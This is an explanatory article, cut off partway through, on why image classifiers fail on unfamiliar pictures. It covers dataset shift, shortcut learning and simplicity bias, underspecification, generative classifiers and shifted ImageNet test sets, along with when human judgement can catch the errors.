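# Why image classifiers fail on unfamiliar images, and which cases human judgement can rescue

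## What a classifier learns and what can change when it is used

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a label from a list, such as "cow", "laptop" or "suspension bridge". Biologists use classifiers to sort photographs from unattended wildlife cameras, and doctors use them to help read medical images. Developers build a classifier from pictures that people have already labelled, rather than by writing rules for what a cow looks like. They adjust a neural network, a mathematical function with millions of adjustable numbers, until its answers agree with the labels. The resulting classifier can be very accurate on pictures like those in the collection and much less accurate on others. A person could easily label some of the pictures it gets wrong, so a practical question is whether anyone can pick out those pictures in time for a person to look at them.

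### Training and testing

For each picture, the network computes one score per class, and a formula called softmax turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to one. These serve as probabilities. The class with the highest probability is the classifier's answer, and the probability attached to it is the classifier's confidence. Training also needs a number for how wrong the network is. The usual choice, which *ML-based approach to classification and generation of structured light propagation* (2026) writes out for a 15-class problem in optics, is the cross-entropy loss:

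loss = −(1/N) × Σ log p_i

Here N is the number of training pictures and p_i is the probability the network gives to the correct label of picture i. With natural logarithms, a picture adds about 0.11 to the sum if its correct label gets a probability of 0.9, and about 2.30 if that label gets 0.1. Training changes the network's numbers in small steps, a batch of pictures at a time, to lower the average.

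A developer wants a classifier to have a low expected loss over all the pictures it will be used on, but nobody can collect those in advance. The textbook chapter *Environment and Distribution Shift* therefore treats the average loss on the training pictures as a practical substitute. The substitute is only as good as the match between the training pictures and those the classifier is later used on. Because the loss is an average, rare kinds of picture also have little effect on it. If 2% of the cow pictures show a cow on sand, those pictures supply 2% of the terms, and a network can reach a low loss while doing badly on nearly all of them.

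Developers hold back some labelled pictures to check the result. *Experimental Analysis of Neural Network-Based Image Classification on the CIFAR-10 Dataset* (2026) describes the usual split, in which training pictures are used to set the network's numbers, validation pictures to guide design choices such as how long to train, and test pictures to make the final estimate of performance. Without this separation, a network that had only memorised its examples could appear to have learned something general. But the held-out pictures normally come from the same source as the training pictures, so the test measures performance only on new pictures of the same sort.

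### ImageNet and two families of model

Much of the research uses ImageNet, a database of labelled photographs organised by the noun hierarchy of WordNet, an electronic dictionary. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes the yearly contest built on it, which used 1,000 classes and, from 2012 to 2014, had 1,281,167 training pictures, 50,000 for validation and 100,000 for testing. The organisers searched for each class name on several image search engines, in several languages, and paid online workers to confirm that each picture showed the object. They collected the validation and test pictures the same way and divided them at random.

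The standard score is top-1 accuracy, the share of pictures on which the model's first choice matches the label. The contest ranked entries by a more lenient measure, top-5 error, which is the share of pictures whose label is not among the model's five best guesses. In 2012 a deep network from the University of Toronto had a top-5 error of 16.4%, against 26.2% for the next team, and most entrants switched to deep networks the following year.

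ImageNet's labels are imperfect, so a model that disagrees with a label has not necessarily misclassified the picture. Russakovsky and colleagues checked 1,500 test pictures and found five errors. Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, had annotators relabel 31,250 validation pictures from 625 of the classes. The annotators did not accept the original label for about 14% of the pictures, and for another 34% they accepted both the original label and at least one other. Part of the discrepancy probably arises because the original workers only had to confirm that a picture contained a named object, while the later annotators had to consider every class that might apply.

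Two kinds of model recur in the evidence. A supervised classifier learns from pictures labelled from a fixed list and can answer only from that list. A vision-language model learns from pictures together with text. The best-known early example is CLIP, which Radford, Kim and colleagues introduced in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021). They collected 400 million pictures with text from the internet and trained two networks together, one for pictures and one for text. Each network turns its input into a list of numbers. Training makes the two lists similar when the picture and text belong together and dissimilar when they do not. To classify a picture, a user supplies the class names as text, and CLIP picks the name whose list is most similar to the picture's. CLIP equalled the ImageNet accuracy of ResNet-50, a standard supervised network, without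 using any of ImageNet's training pictures.

Later vision-language models include chat models, which accept a picture and a question and reply in free text. Kisel and colleagues put both families through the same test, with these top-1 accuracies:

| Model | Family | Original labels | New labels | Pictures whose single label changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EVA-02 | supervised | 90.1% | 90.0% | 26.8% |
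| SigLIP 2 (largest) | vision-language, CLIP-style | 84.1% | 87.1% | 33.9% |
| GPT-4o | vision-language, chat | 76.4% | 82.4% | 38.3% |
| Qwen3-VL | vision-language, chat | 68.7% | 76.7% | 37.9% |

The supervised model leads on average, but the order nearly reverses in the last column. The reversal is not very surprising, because those pictures were chosen for having wrong original labels, and a model that reproduces those labels will be wrong. Still, it suggests that EVA-02 had learned some of ImageNet's labelling habits along with its objects. The test used the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, so current chat models may do better.

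### Dataset shift and its kinds

Write P(x, y) for the probability of meeting picture x together with correct label y. Dataset shift is any difference between this joint distribution in training and in use:

P_train(x, y) ≠ P_use(x, y)

The term goes back to a 2009 book, Quiñonero-Candela's *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning*. Researchers had been using half a dozen names for the same thing, and Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012), in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, recommended this one for every case. They sorted the cases by splitting the joint distribution into two factors, which one can do in two ways:

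P(x, y) = P(x) P(y|x) = P(y) P(x|y)

P(y|x) is the probability that label y is right for picture x, and P(x|y) is the probability of picture x among pictures with label y.

In covariate shift, P(x) changes and P(y|x) stays fixed. For example, a classifier trained on photographs of cats and dogs might be given cartoons of them, which look different but have the same labels. In label shift, P(y) changes and P(x|y) stays fixed. Developers might train a classifier on equal numbers of pictures from each of 1,000 classes, then release it to people who photograph dogs far more often than harps. In concept shift, the correct label for an image changes, so P(y|x) differs, although P(x) may be the same. *Environment and Distribution Shift* gives the example of American names for soft drinks, which vary by region, so a photograph of a can might need the label "soda" in one state and "pop" in another.

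Most real cases don't fit these definitions neatly. Moreno-Torres and colleagues use covariate shift only for problems where the input determines the label, and label shift only for problems where the label determines the input. Photographs fit both descriptions, since the cow causes the pixels but the annotator chooses the label by looking at them. Both shifts can also occur together. Moving a wildlife camera to another valley changes both the background and the mix of species, and *Factorizable joint shift revisited* (2026) notes the criticism that neither covariate shift nor label shift is enough by itself for common tasks.

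However, some assumption about the change is unavoidable. Suppose the pictures stayed the same but everyone agreed to call cats "dogs" and dogs "cats". No one could detect the change from unlabelled pictures, and every previously correct answer would be wrong.

### The same model, a lower average

Suppose a model recognises 98% of cows on grass and 40% of cows on sand. At first 2% of the cow pictures show sand and the rest show grass. If the share showing sand later rises to 50%, the proportion of cows the model recognises falls from about 97% to 69%.

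Before: 0.98 × 98% + 0.02 × 40% = 96.8%

After: 0.50 × 98% + 0.50 × 40% = 69%

Average accuracy has fallen by almost 28 points only because the proportions of the different kinds of picture have changed. The model is the same, and no kind of picture has become harder to classify. University of Pennsylvania lecture notes titled *distribution shift* call this form of covariate shift subpopulation shift.

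The model therefore had this weakness from the start. In the first 10,000 pictures it makes 316 errors, 120 of them on just 200 pictures of cows on sand. Suppose a person recognises 90% of cows on any ground. On the 200 sand pictures, the person is right 180 times and the model 80 times, so there are at least 100 pictures that the person gets right and the model gets wrong. Such a set of pictures is a case-level gap. You cannot calculate its size from average accuracy, which is 90% for the person and 96.8% for the model, and a manager who compared only those two figures would see no reason to involve the person.

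After the shift, giving every picture to the person can also be a mistake. The person's average accuracy is now 21 points higher than the model's, but the person is less accurate on cows standing on grass, which the model still gets right 98% of the time. Avoiding that loss requires someone to know which pictures the model still classifies better.

If developers knew the new proportions, they could correct for them in training by weighting each picture by the ratio of its probability in use to its probability in the training set. Here each cow on sand would get a weight of 25 and each cow on grass a weight of about one half. If the training set had no cows on sand, the ratio would be infinite and no weighting would help.

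The 40% is made up, but real classifiers have the same problem. In 2018 Beery, Van Horn and Perona, in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, tested a commercial recognition service on photographs of cows. It labelled the cow in an alpine pasture correctly with a confidence of 0.99, but for a cow on a beach its top five labels included water and seashore and not cow. They also ran a controlled test with pictures from wildlife cameras in the American Southwest. Their classifier's top-1 error was 19.06% on new pictures from cameras that had supplied training pictures and 41.04% on pictures from other cameras. The mix of species was similar in both groups, so label shift probably does not explain the difference. The background does not obviously explain all of it either. When the researchers cropped the pictures tightly around the animals, the error fell to 8.14% for the familiar cameras and 19.56%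 for the others, which is still more than twice as high.

Newer models have reduced the problem but not removed it. *Stranger Things* (Gairola, Xie and colleagues, 2026) compares models' scores on photographs of objects with their usual companions and with unusual ones, such as a skateboard with a person or with a cat. Across five families of current models, scores were between 5.4 and 11.0 percentage points lower with unusual companions. The study tests the effect of neighbouring objects rather than the ground underfoot, so it does not directly update the 2018 result, but these drops are much smaller than the 58 points in the invented example.

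### What "out-of-distribution" means

Researchers call a picture in-distribution if it comes from the same distribution as the training data and out-of-distribution if it comes from a different one. The terms only make sense relative to a particular training set. *FOCUS* (2021), a collection of familiar objects in common and uncommon settings, gives the example of a plane on water, which is out-of-distribution for a model trained on ImageNet because ImageNet's classes do not cover the kinds of plane that land on water. Seaplanes are not especially rare in the world, whereas a ship on grass is unusual both there and in ImageNet. A picture can therefore be unfamiliar to a model without being strange to a person, though it is hard to say what a person's "training set" would be.

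The term "out-of-distribution" is harder to define for vision-language models. Lin, Bai and colleagues note in *OODBench* (2026) that most developers of leading models do not release their training data, and that a model trained on open-ended text has no fixed list of classes for a picture to fall outside. They instead define an object as out-of-distribution if it has little to do with the main subject of the scene or appears in an abnormal form. They find such objects using the matching scores of CLIP-like models, followed by human checks. This method is workable, but it brings the definition close to "pictures that are hard for models of this type", so calling a picture out-of-distribution can hardly serve as an independent explanation of why a model fails on it.

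### Two meanings of "context"

People who say that a classifier "lacks context" can mean two different things. One is scene context, which is what surrounds an object in the picture, like the grass around a cow. A classifier has full access to scene context, and the problem is more often that it relies on it too heavily, for example by answering "cow" because it detects grass. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020) notes that people also use surroundings, reacting faster to objects in expected places, but that their accuracy drops much less than a classifier's when the usual surroundings are missing.

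The other meaning is knowledge that is not in the pixels. For example, a photograph might show a child at a front door with a round, blurred shape in a net bag. Someone who knows what children usually carry home from football practice will guess a ball, using commonsense knowledge that applies to any such picture. The child's father may know what the shape is because he packed the bag, which is a fact about this one occasion.

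A supervised classifier has no obvious way to get either. It was trained on pictures and labels, and in use it receives only pixels, with no information about who took the picture or what happened beforehand. A vision-language model may have learned a good deal about football practice from its training text, but it would take experiments to find out whether it applies that knowledge to a given picture. The father's fact is available to it only if someone types it in.

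*Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) discusses a related distinction, between asymmetries of capability and of information. A person who recognises the cow on the beach from the same photograph that the model received has an advantage in capability, which a better model could erase. The father's advantage is one of information, so a better model with the same input would not remove it. *A Model of Integrated Information Processing in Human-AI Interaction* (2026) lists intentions and local constraints among the information that people supply, and mentions a patient's language abilities, which a medical device cannot easily assess.

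A laboratory comparison in which people and models see the same isolated pictures can therefore measure the first advantage but mostly leaves out the second, because the volunteers know nothing about the occasion either. Outside the laboratory this information is available, but people do not always use it. According to *Toward Supporting Perceptual Complementarity in Human-AI Collaboration via Reflection on Unobservables* (2022), decision-makers in many settings do not clearly know what information the algorithm already has, so they may struggle to judge when their own knowledge should change its answer.

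## Theory of why training success does not carry over

The invented model in the previous section was already poor at recognising cows on sand before the mix of pictures changed. Theorists have studied how much accuracy a model can lose when the pictures change, and why training produces weaknesses like this one. A general theorem bounds the drop in accuracy, but the bound is usually too loose to be useful in practice. The work on training is more informative, although most of it concerns networks and data far simpler than those behind a real photograph classifier.

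### A bound on the error in use

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved a limit on how badly a classifier can do on new data. Take a task with two classes, and let H be the set of classifiers that training could produce. For any classifier h in H:

error_use(h) ≤ error_train(h) + ½d + λ

Here error_train(h) is the error rate on fresh pictures from the training source, which an ordinary test estimates.

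The quantity d measures how much the pictures met in use differ from those in the training source. Two classifiers in H may disagree more often on one set of pictures than on the other, and ½d is the largest gap between these two rates for any pair in H. Estimating d requires no labels, because it uses only the classifiers' answers.

The last term, λ, is the lowest total error that any classifier in H can achieve when its error on the training source is added to its error in use. If λ is large, no classifier in H does well on both, and there is little hope of finding one that works well in use by training on the training pictures alone.

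The proof compares h with the best joint classifier, h*. Whenever h is wrong in use, either h* is wrong too or the two disagree, so the error of h in use is at most the error of h* in use plus their rate of disagreement there. That rate can be at most ½d higher in use than on the training source. On the training source, the two can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, so their rate of disagreement there is at most the sum of their errors. Combining these inequalities gives the bound.

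The theorem assumes very little. It even allows the correct label for a picture to change, in which case λ grows. Because the theorem is so general, ½d describes the worst pair of classifiers in H, which may be unrelated to the classifier a developer has trained. If H contains deep networks, one of them can probably distinguish old pictures from new ones almost perfectly, perhaps by a slight colour cast from a different camera. Then ½d is close to 1, and the upper bound on the error rate exceeds 100%, so it rules nothing out.

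Estimating d from a finite sample adds another penalty, which grows with the VC dimension of H, the largest number of examples that its classifiers can label in every possible way. With a VC dimension of one million and one million unlabelled pictures from each source, the penalty is about 21, even though an error rate cannot exceed 1. Nobody can calculate λ without labelled pictures from the place of use, which the developer usually lacks.

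### A shortcut worked through

A small example shows how a shortcut causes errors and how little we can learn about it from the bound. Suppose every picture shows a cow or a camel, equally often, and a classifier receives only two features. The object feature, taken from the animal's shape, indicates the correct label 90% of the time, in training and in use. The background feature, grass or sand, indicates the correct label 95% of the time in training but only 20% in use. Given the label, the two features are independent.

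The best classifier for the training data weighs each feature by its log-odds. A cow-like shape is right nine times for each time it is wrong, so it makes "cow" nine times as likely as "camel" and gets a weight of ln 9 = 2.20. Grass makes "cow" 19 times as likely, so it gets a weight of ln 19 = 2.94. The classifier adds the weights for each label and chooses the label with the larger total, so it follows the background whenever shape and background conflict.

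| Object feature | Background feature | Share in training | Share in use | Classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| right | right | 85.5% | 18% | right |
| right | wrong | 4.5% | 72% | wrong |
| wrong | right | 9.5% | 2% | right |
| wrong | wrong | 0.5% | 8% | wrong |

The classifier is therefore 95% accurate in training and 20% accurate in use, while the object feature alone would give 90% accuracy in both. The training procedure is not at fault, because no rule based on these two features can do better than 95% on the training distribution. More pictures from the same source would not help, because the background would still predict the label better than the object does.

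Suppose, as a simplification, that a person judges by the animal alone and ignores the surroundings. Out of 10,000 pictures, the person is right and the classifier wrong on 450 in training and on 7,200 in use. The classifier's confidence is 99.4% when the features agree and 68% when they conflict, and all 7,200 pictures are in the lower-confidence group. Sending that whole group to the person would raise accuracy in use from 20% to 90%, although the person would have to look at 7,400 of the 10,000 pictures. The 68% confidence would be a badly misleading guide to accuracy, because the classifier is right on fewer than 3% of the pictures in that group.

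A different classifier that used only the background would be exactly as accurate, but its confidence would be 95% on every picture, so nobody could use that confidence to decide which pictures to hand over to a person. It therefore matters a good deal whether a trained network keeps some weight on the object, even when that weight changes none of its answers.

The bound ranks the object rule and the background rule in the wrong order. Let H contain both rules. They disagree on 14% of pictures in training and 74% in use, so ½d is 0.60. The object rule has the lowest combined error, 0.10 + 0.10, so λ is 0.20. For the background rule, the bound is 0.05 + 0.60 + 0.20 = 0.85, close to its true error in use of 0.80. For the object rule, the bound is 0.10 + 0.60 + 0.20 = 0.90, but its true error in use is 0.10. Since ½d and λ are the same for every classifier in H, the bound ranks classifiers by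 training error alone.

### Why networks use the background when the object would do

Using the background improves the example classifier's accuracy in training, since the object feature is wrong for a tenth of the training pictures. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call such failures structural, meaning that the rule that does best on the training distribution has to include the shortcut. They cite a skin-lesion classifier that relied on ink marks doctors had drawn around lesions they judged cancerous. The marks may have carried information that was not visible in the skin, in which case a classifier that ignored them would have scored worse in testing.

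An animal's shape is nearly always enough to tell whether it is a cow, so a network could reach almost perfect training accuracy from shape alone. If it relies on the pasture in the background instead, the reason must be how networks learn.

One possible explanation is simplicity bias, the tendency of gradient descent (training in small steps that lower the loss) to arrive at simple rules. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) ranks a feature's simplicity by how many straight pieces the boundary between the classes needs when a classifier uses that feature alone. The boundary needs one piece if one class has high values and the other has low values, and two if one class has middle values and the other has values at both ends.

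One proof covers a network with one hidden layer, trained on data with two useful features. Either feature alone predicts the label perfectly, but the first needs only one threshold to separate the classes, while the second needs two. The trained network relies almost entirely on the first feature, and its weights on the second hardly move from their random starting values. The proof assumes that all other inputs are noise, and it requires starting weights drawn in a particular way, a training set whose size falls in a certain range, and the hinge loss, which drops to zero once the network classifies an example correctly by a set margin.

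In one experiment on larger networks, each picture consisted of a handwritten digit above a photograph, with zeros always above cars and ones always above trucks. Four standard image networks reached 100% accuracy using only the digit. Shuffling the photographs did not change their answers, but shuffling the digits reduced their accuracy to chance. One of the four networks reached 95.4% accuracy on the photographs alone, so the photographs were not too hard to learn.

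In another experiment, the simple feature could predict only 95% of the labels, while each of several complex features could predict all of them. The networks still used only the simple feature and reached about 95% accuracy, although networks of the same kind reached 100% when the researchers removed the simple feature. These networks are of the unhelpful sort described above, because the complex features have no influence on their output, so a conflict between those features and the simple one does not lower their confidence.

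It is uncertain how far this applies to real photographs. Shah and colleagues only conjecture that it does, and the idea that backgrounds are simple in their sense is also a hypothesis. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) point out in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* that such experiments used artificial data because the field had no general, rigorous definition of a feature. Their own definition covers networks with one hidden layer.

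*Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur, 2020) showed that a classifier can learn to depend on a shortcut that is no simpler than the object. In the tasks studied, which ought to be easy, a straight boundary on the object features separates the labels perfectly, and those features have the same distribution in training and in use. The shortcut takes only two values, is independent of the object features given the label, and enters the classifier as a separate input. Linear classifiers, which multiply each feature by a weight and add up the results, may still use the shortcut.

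One cause is what they call geometric skew. Under some conditions, long training leads a linear classifier towards the smallest weights that still give every training example a score of at least 1 on the correct side. Nagarajan and colleagues observed that the weights needed for this grow with the number of examples, probably because a larger set contains more awkward ones. Suppose that 95 of 100 cows stand on grass. Separating all 100 by shape takes large weights. It takes smaller ones to let the background deal with the 95 and make the shape weights just large enough for the other five. Let r be the size of the shape weights needed for the exceptions alone, divided by the size needed for all the examples. If the background takes the values +1 and −1, its weight w satisfies:

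1 − 2√r ≤ w ≤ 1/r − 1

With r = 0.04, w is at least 0.6. Reversing the background then lowers an example's score by at least 1.2, enough to turn a correct score of 1 into a wrong answer. With r = 0.9, w is at most 0.11, so the same reversal does little harm.

The other cause, statistical skew, comes from stopping training after a finite time. At the start, every example has about the same influence on the weights. If the background agrees with the label 95% of the time, the first step moves the background's weight by 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90 for every 1.00 it moves the object's weight. Later steps undo this very slowly, because examples that the classifier already gets right have little influence. The background's share of the score shrinks roughly as 1/ln t, where t is the training time, so halving that share requires squaring t, for example from a thousand steps to a million.

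Nagarajan and colleagues also found this effect in neural networks. They duplicated the pictures with the usual shortcut until they outnumbered the exceptions ten to one. The copies added no new shapes, so the geometry did not change, but networks trained on them were less robust when the shortcut changed. They proved that the shortcut does no harm to linear classifiers on these easy tasks when both skews are absent. They do not extend this proof to deep networks, where they expect other causes of failure as well.

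### Different rules with the same test score

These explanations suggest that every network trained on the same pictures should have much the same defects. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* describes a toy problem in which several rules fit the training pictures equally well. Each picture shows either a star in the top right or bottom left corner, or a moon in the top left or bottom right. A network can separate the two by shape, by location, or by counting white pixels, since the moons are smaller. All three rules also work on similar test pictures. A simple network learned to use location, and its accuracy fell to chance when the shapes appeared elsewhere. Nothing in the training pictures indicated that people wanted the network to use shape.

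The article traces shortcuts to a combination of network design, training data, loss and training procedure. A convolutional network, which applies the same small filters across the whole picture, could not have learned the location rule. The cross-entropy loss contributes because it drives little further learning once a simple rule works. A picture whose correct label already has a probability of 0.99 has a fiftieth of the influence on the output scores that it would have at 0.5. The article is a review that proposes a common explanation but does not prove it. It also presupposes an "intended" rule, which, as it notes, depends on what people want.

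D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many classifiers that do equally well on the usual test but behave differently on other data. To check for this, they trained 50 copies of ResNet-50 on ImageNet, changing only the random seed, which sets details such as the starting weights. On ordinary test pictures, the copies averaged 75.9% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions, the average was 19.7% and the standard deviation 2.4 points. A copy's accuracy on the ordinary pictures barely predicted its accuracy on the pixelated ones.

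Two copies of a model gave different answers on 24.5% of ordinary pictures from 113 classes. On ObjectNet, which shows the same classes in unusual positions and settings, they disagreed on 50.9% of pictures, although total accuracy hardly varied from copy to copy. Some of the increase is unavoidable, since models that are usually wrong have more ways to differ. Still, a list of the pictures one copy gets wrong may be a poor guide to which ones the next copy will get wrong.

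The same thing happened with ten copies of a network that detects diabetic eye disease. Two of the copies had nearly identical relationships between confidence and accuracy on the camera types in the training data, but markedly different ones on a camera type that neither was trained on.

All these networks date from 2020 or earlier. D'Amour and colleagues found the same variation in a larger network trained on far more data, so scale had not removed it by then. Few organisations could afford to repeat the test on today's largest models, because it requires training the same model many times.

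### When the shortcut wins

*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) supports the claim that networks learn shortcuts early, but qualifies the claim that they learn nothing else. It analyses a two-layer network with both layers trained together on the logistic loss, the two-class form of cross-entropy. The true label depends on whether two inputs are equal or different, so neither predicts it alone. A third input is a shortcut that agrees with the label on most examples.

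They proved that the network learns the shortcut first, exponentially fast, and that this slows its learning of the true rule. As the number of inputs grows, accuracy approaches 100% on examples where the shortcut is right and 0% where it is wrong, even with enough examples to learn the true rule if the shortcut were absent. However, the full proof requires the share of exceptions to shrink towards zero as the number of inputs grows. When the share stays constant, their preliminary evidence suggests that the network eventually learns the true rule too, without forgetting the shortcut.

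*When Data Imbalance Helps* (2026) offers a reason why a network might eventually learn the true rule. Once the network classifies the shortcut examples confidently, they have little further influence on training, and the exceptions account for more of the remaining influence. In a sufficiently capable network, this can overcome the simplicity bias. The fading influence that *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* says causes shortcuts may therefore also help to correct them, if there are enough exceptions and training continues for long enough.

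How strong does a shortcut have to be to come first? In an idealised model, *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) derives an exact condition. The shortcut initially grows faster than the true feature if and only if

β_s (2α − 1) > β_c

where β_s and β_c are the strengths of the shortcut and the true feature in the input, and α is the share of examples on which the shortcut agrees with the label. At α = 0.95 the shortcut needs to be only about 1.1 times as strong as the true feature. At α = 0.60 it would have to be five times as strong. A modest number of cows on sand could therefore make a large difference, at least at the start of training.

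The total amount of training data also matters, and more of it can either help or hurt on unfamiliar images. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) treats learning as a search for the shortest description of the training labels. The description's length is the number of bits needed to write down a rule, plus some extra bits for each picture that the rule predicts imperfectly. Suppose that a background rule takes 100 bits plus 0.5 per picture, and an object rule takes 1,000 bits plus 0.1 per picture. The background rule gives the shorter description up to 2,250 pictures, and the object rule does beyond that. A more elaborate rule that also works out where each picture comes from might take 10,000 bits plus 0.05 per picture. Above 180,000 pictures it gives the shortest description, but it may fail in any place that the training set did not cover.

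The numbers are made up, but Marty and colleagues found changes of this kind in networks trained on handwritten digits with coloured ink and small watermarks. Their theory treats a network as an ideal compressor, which is an approximation. It also gives developers no way to find the safe range for real photographs.

### Training a model of the whole picture

All the networks so far learn P(y|x), the probability of the label given the picture, and they can stop improving as soon as any feature predicts the label. Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025), in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, argue that this objective is itself part of the problem. A generative classifier instead learns P(x|y), a model of what pictures with each label look like, and then obtains the label from Bayes' rule:

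P(y|x) ∝ P(x|y) P(y)

A network that has to account for the whole picture cannot stop at the grass.

The image classifiers are diffusion models, which learn to remove random noise from an image. To classify an image, the program adds noise to it and has the model remove the noise once for each possible label, as if that label were correct. It repeats this with different noise and chooses the label with the lowest average error. The text classifier is a language model trained to start from the label and predict the words that follow.

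Li and colleagues compared this method with standard training on five benchmarks, starting every model from scratch. "Shifted" in the table means accuracy at a new hospital for Camelyon and, for the other benchmarks, accuracy on the worst-performing group, such as blond men in CelebA. For FMoW, the pictures also come from a later period.

| Benchmark | Standard, ordinary test | Standard, shifted | Generative, ordinary test | Generative, shifted |
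|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds (land or water bird) | 88.8% | 32.2% | 96.8% | 79.4% |
| CelebA (blond or not) | 92.4% | 50.5% | 91.2% | 69.4% |
| Camelyon (slides of cells) | 95.2% | 78.3% | 98.3% | 90.8% |
| FMoW (satellite images) | 51.1% | 27.5% | 62.8% | 35.8% |
| CivilComments (toxic text) | 90.6% | 53.3% | 79.8% | 61.4% |

The generative classifiers did better under shift on all five benchmarks, and on three they also did better on the ordinary test. On CivilComments, they gained 8 points on the worst group but lost almost 11 points of ordinary accuracy. On CelebA, a simpler method that rebalances the training data reached 68.9% on the worst group and 94.1% on the ordinary test, so the generative classifier has hardly any advantage there.

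Enlarging the standard network did not help on Waterbirds, which suggests that the generative models did not do better merely because they were larger. The generative image models had 395 million adjustable numbers, against 26 million in the smallest standard network. On CivilComments, Li and colleagues compared training objectives using identical networks. Standard training reached 35.7% on the worst group, and adding an objective that modelled the text without regard to its label made no real difference, at 35.4%. Modelling the text given the label reached 61.4%. This is fairly strong evidence that the objective is responsible for the improvement, at least on that dataset.

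Li and colleagues used a toy analysis to show when to expect a generative classifier to rely less on shortcuts. They compared logistic regression, a standard linear classifier, with linear discriminant analysis, a generative method that fits a bell-shaped distribution to each class. In their data, the object feature averages +1 for one class and −1 for the other, with a standard deviation of 0.15, so its sign almost always matches the class. A shortcut feature matches the label 90% of the time, and about a thousand other features are noise. Linear discriminant analysis put almost no weight on the shortcut after as few as 16 examples, whereas logistic regression needed thousands before its reliance on the shortcut faded.

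With the standard deviation raised to 0.6, the generative method did worse than logistic regression, both on ordinary data and under shift, because it weights each feature by how consistent it is within a class. If the shortcut takes the values +1 and −1 and there is plenty of data, the shortcut's weight is 5% of the object's at a standard deviation of 0.15 and 80% at 0.6. At 0.6, the generative method would be right on only about 63% of the examples where the shortcut points the wrong way.

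The same limit applies to the cows and camels. A generative classifier that modelled those training pictures perfectly would, by Bayes' rule, have the same weights of 2.20 and 2.94 and the same 20% accuracy in use. Generative training can help when the object is the more reliable guide in the training data and ordinary training fails to use it, but not when the shortcut is more reliable. The method also requires a lot of computation. A problem with 1,000 classes takes at least 1,000 passes through the network for each picture, and Li and colleagues call the computation currently required impractically high.

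### How often the conditions hold

None of these results shows how often a classifier in use meets such conditions. In the cow and camel example, the classifier's accuracy in use is the share of pictures whose background agrees with the label. The classifier is far worse than the object rule when that share is 20%, but better when it is above 90%, in which case removing the shortcut would lower accuracy. No theorem gives that share, and the proofs about training also depend on how strong the shortcut is and how many exceptions the training set contains. For real photographs, people often do not know which features a network uses.

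In *A New Framework to Analyse the Distributional Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, Khaitan and Banerjee (2026) say that finding a principled way to analyse robustness to such changes is still an open problem. They propose a measure of how distinctly a network separates its classes internally, and found less separation on stylised versions of ImageNet's objects than on ordinary photographs. A developer can use the measure to detect that something has changed, but not to predict the number of errors. To estimate that number, someone has to label pictures from where the classifier is used. A random sample of 200 would give the classifier's accuracy to within about seven percentage points, though only for that place and period.

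## Test sets collected anew or drawn from other sources

Labelling pictures from every place where a classifier might be used would be expensive, so researchers have built shared test sets of unfamiliar images instead. They keep the classes a model was trained on, take the pictures from elsewhere, and compare the model's accuracy on them with its accuracy on the ordinary test. Most of these sets use ImageNet's classes. The results are averages, and much of the research since 2020 examines the variation behind them.

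### A second ImageNet

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built a new test set, ImageNetV2, by following ImageNet's original procedure as closely as they could. They gathered new pictures from about the same years on Flickr, the photo-sharing site that ImageNet's makers had searched. They then paid online workers to repeat the original checking task. Each worker saw a grid of 48 pictures with the name of a class and selected the ones that showed it. At least ten workers judged each picture, and the share who selected it is its selection frequency. The team drew ten pictures for each of the 1,000 classes, aiming to match the selection frequencies of the original validation pictures, and removed mislabelled ones by hand.

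Every model did worse on the new test set. The best one, from 2018, fell from 82.9% to 72.2%, and AlexNet, the Toronto network that won the 2012 contest, fell from 56.5% to 44.0%. Chance cannot explain this, because with 10,000 pictures it moves a score by only about one point. Overuse of the old test also seems an unlikely cause. Developers had compared models on the same validation pictures for years and might have favoured models that happened to suit them, but the newest models should then have lost the most, and they lost slightly less than the old ones. Recht and colleagues could not rule out an effect of overuse that lowers every score equally, but they thought it more likely that the new pictures were slightly harder.

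They had good evidence that small differences in selection matter. From the same pool of Flickr pictures they built two more test sets, changing only the rule for choosing among correctly labelled pictures:

| Rule for choosing pictures | Average selection frequency | Average change in top-1 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Match the original validation set | 0.73 | −11.8 points |
| At least 0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 points |
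| The ten highest in each class | 0.93 | +2.1 points |

The choice of rule changes accuracy by about 14 points, roughly the gap between the best convolutional network tested and the weakest one that came after AlexNet.

The first row is puzzling because the models did much worse on the new pictures, although the workers found them at least as clear as the original validation pictures, which had an average selection frequency of 0.71. The explanation may be partly statistical. Ten workers give only a rough estimate of how clear a picture is, so some unclear pictures score well by chance. If the pool held many unclear pictures, matching the measured frequencies would have let in too many of these.

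### Test sets that differ more

Other researchers deliberately built test sets that differ from ImageNet. In 2019, Barbu and colleagues published ObjectNet, which shows objects in unusual positions and settings. Critics have questioned some of its labels, but classifiers' accuracy still drops substantially after allowing for that. ImageNet-R contains paintings, sculptures and other renditions of 200 ImageNet classes, and ImageNet-Sketch contains sketches. ImageNet-C takes existing ImageNet pictures and adds noise, blur, artificial fog or heavy compression.

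*What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested a small CLIP model from 2021 on most of these sets. It also tested more than 20 methods of test-time adaptation, which adjust a model's answers using the unlabelled pictures it is currently receiving. The last column gives the best result from any of these methods on each set.

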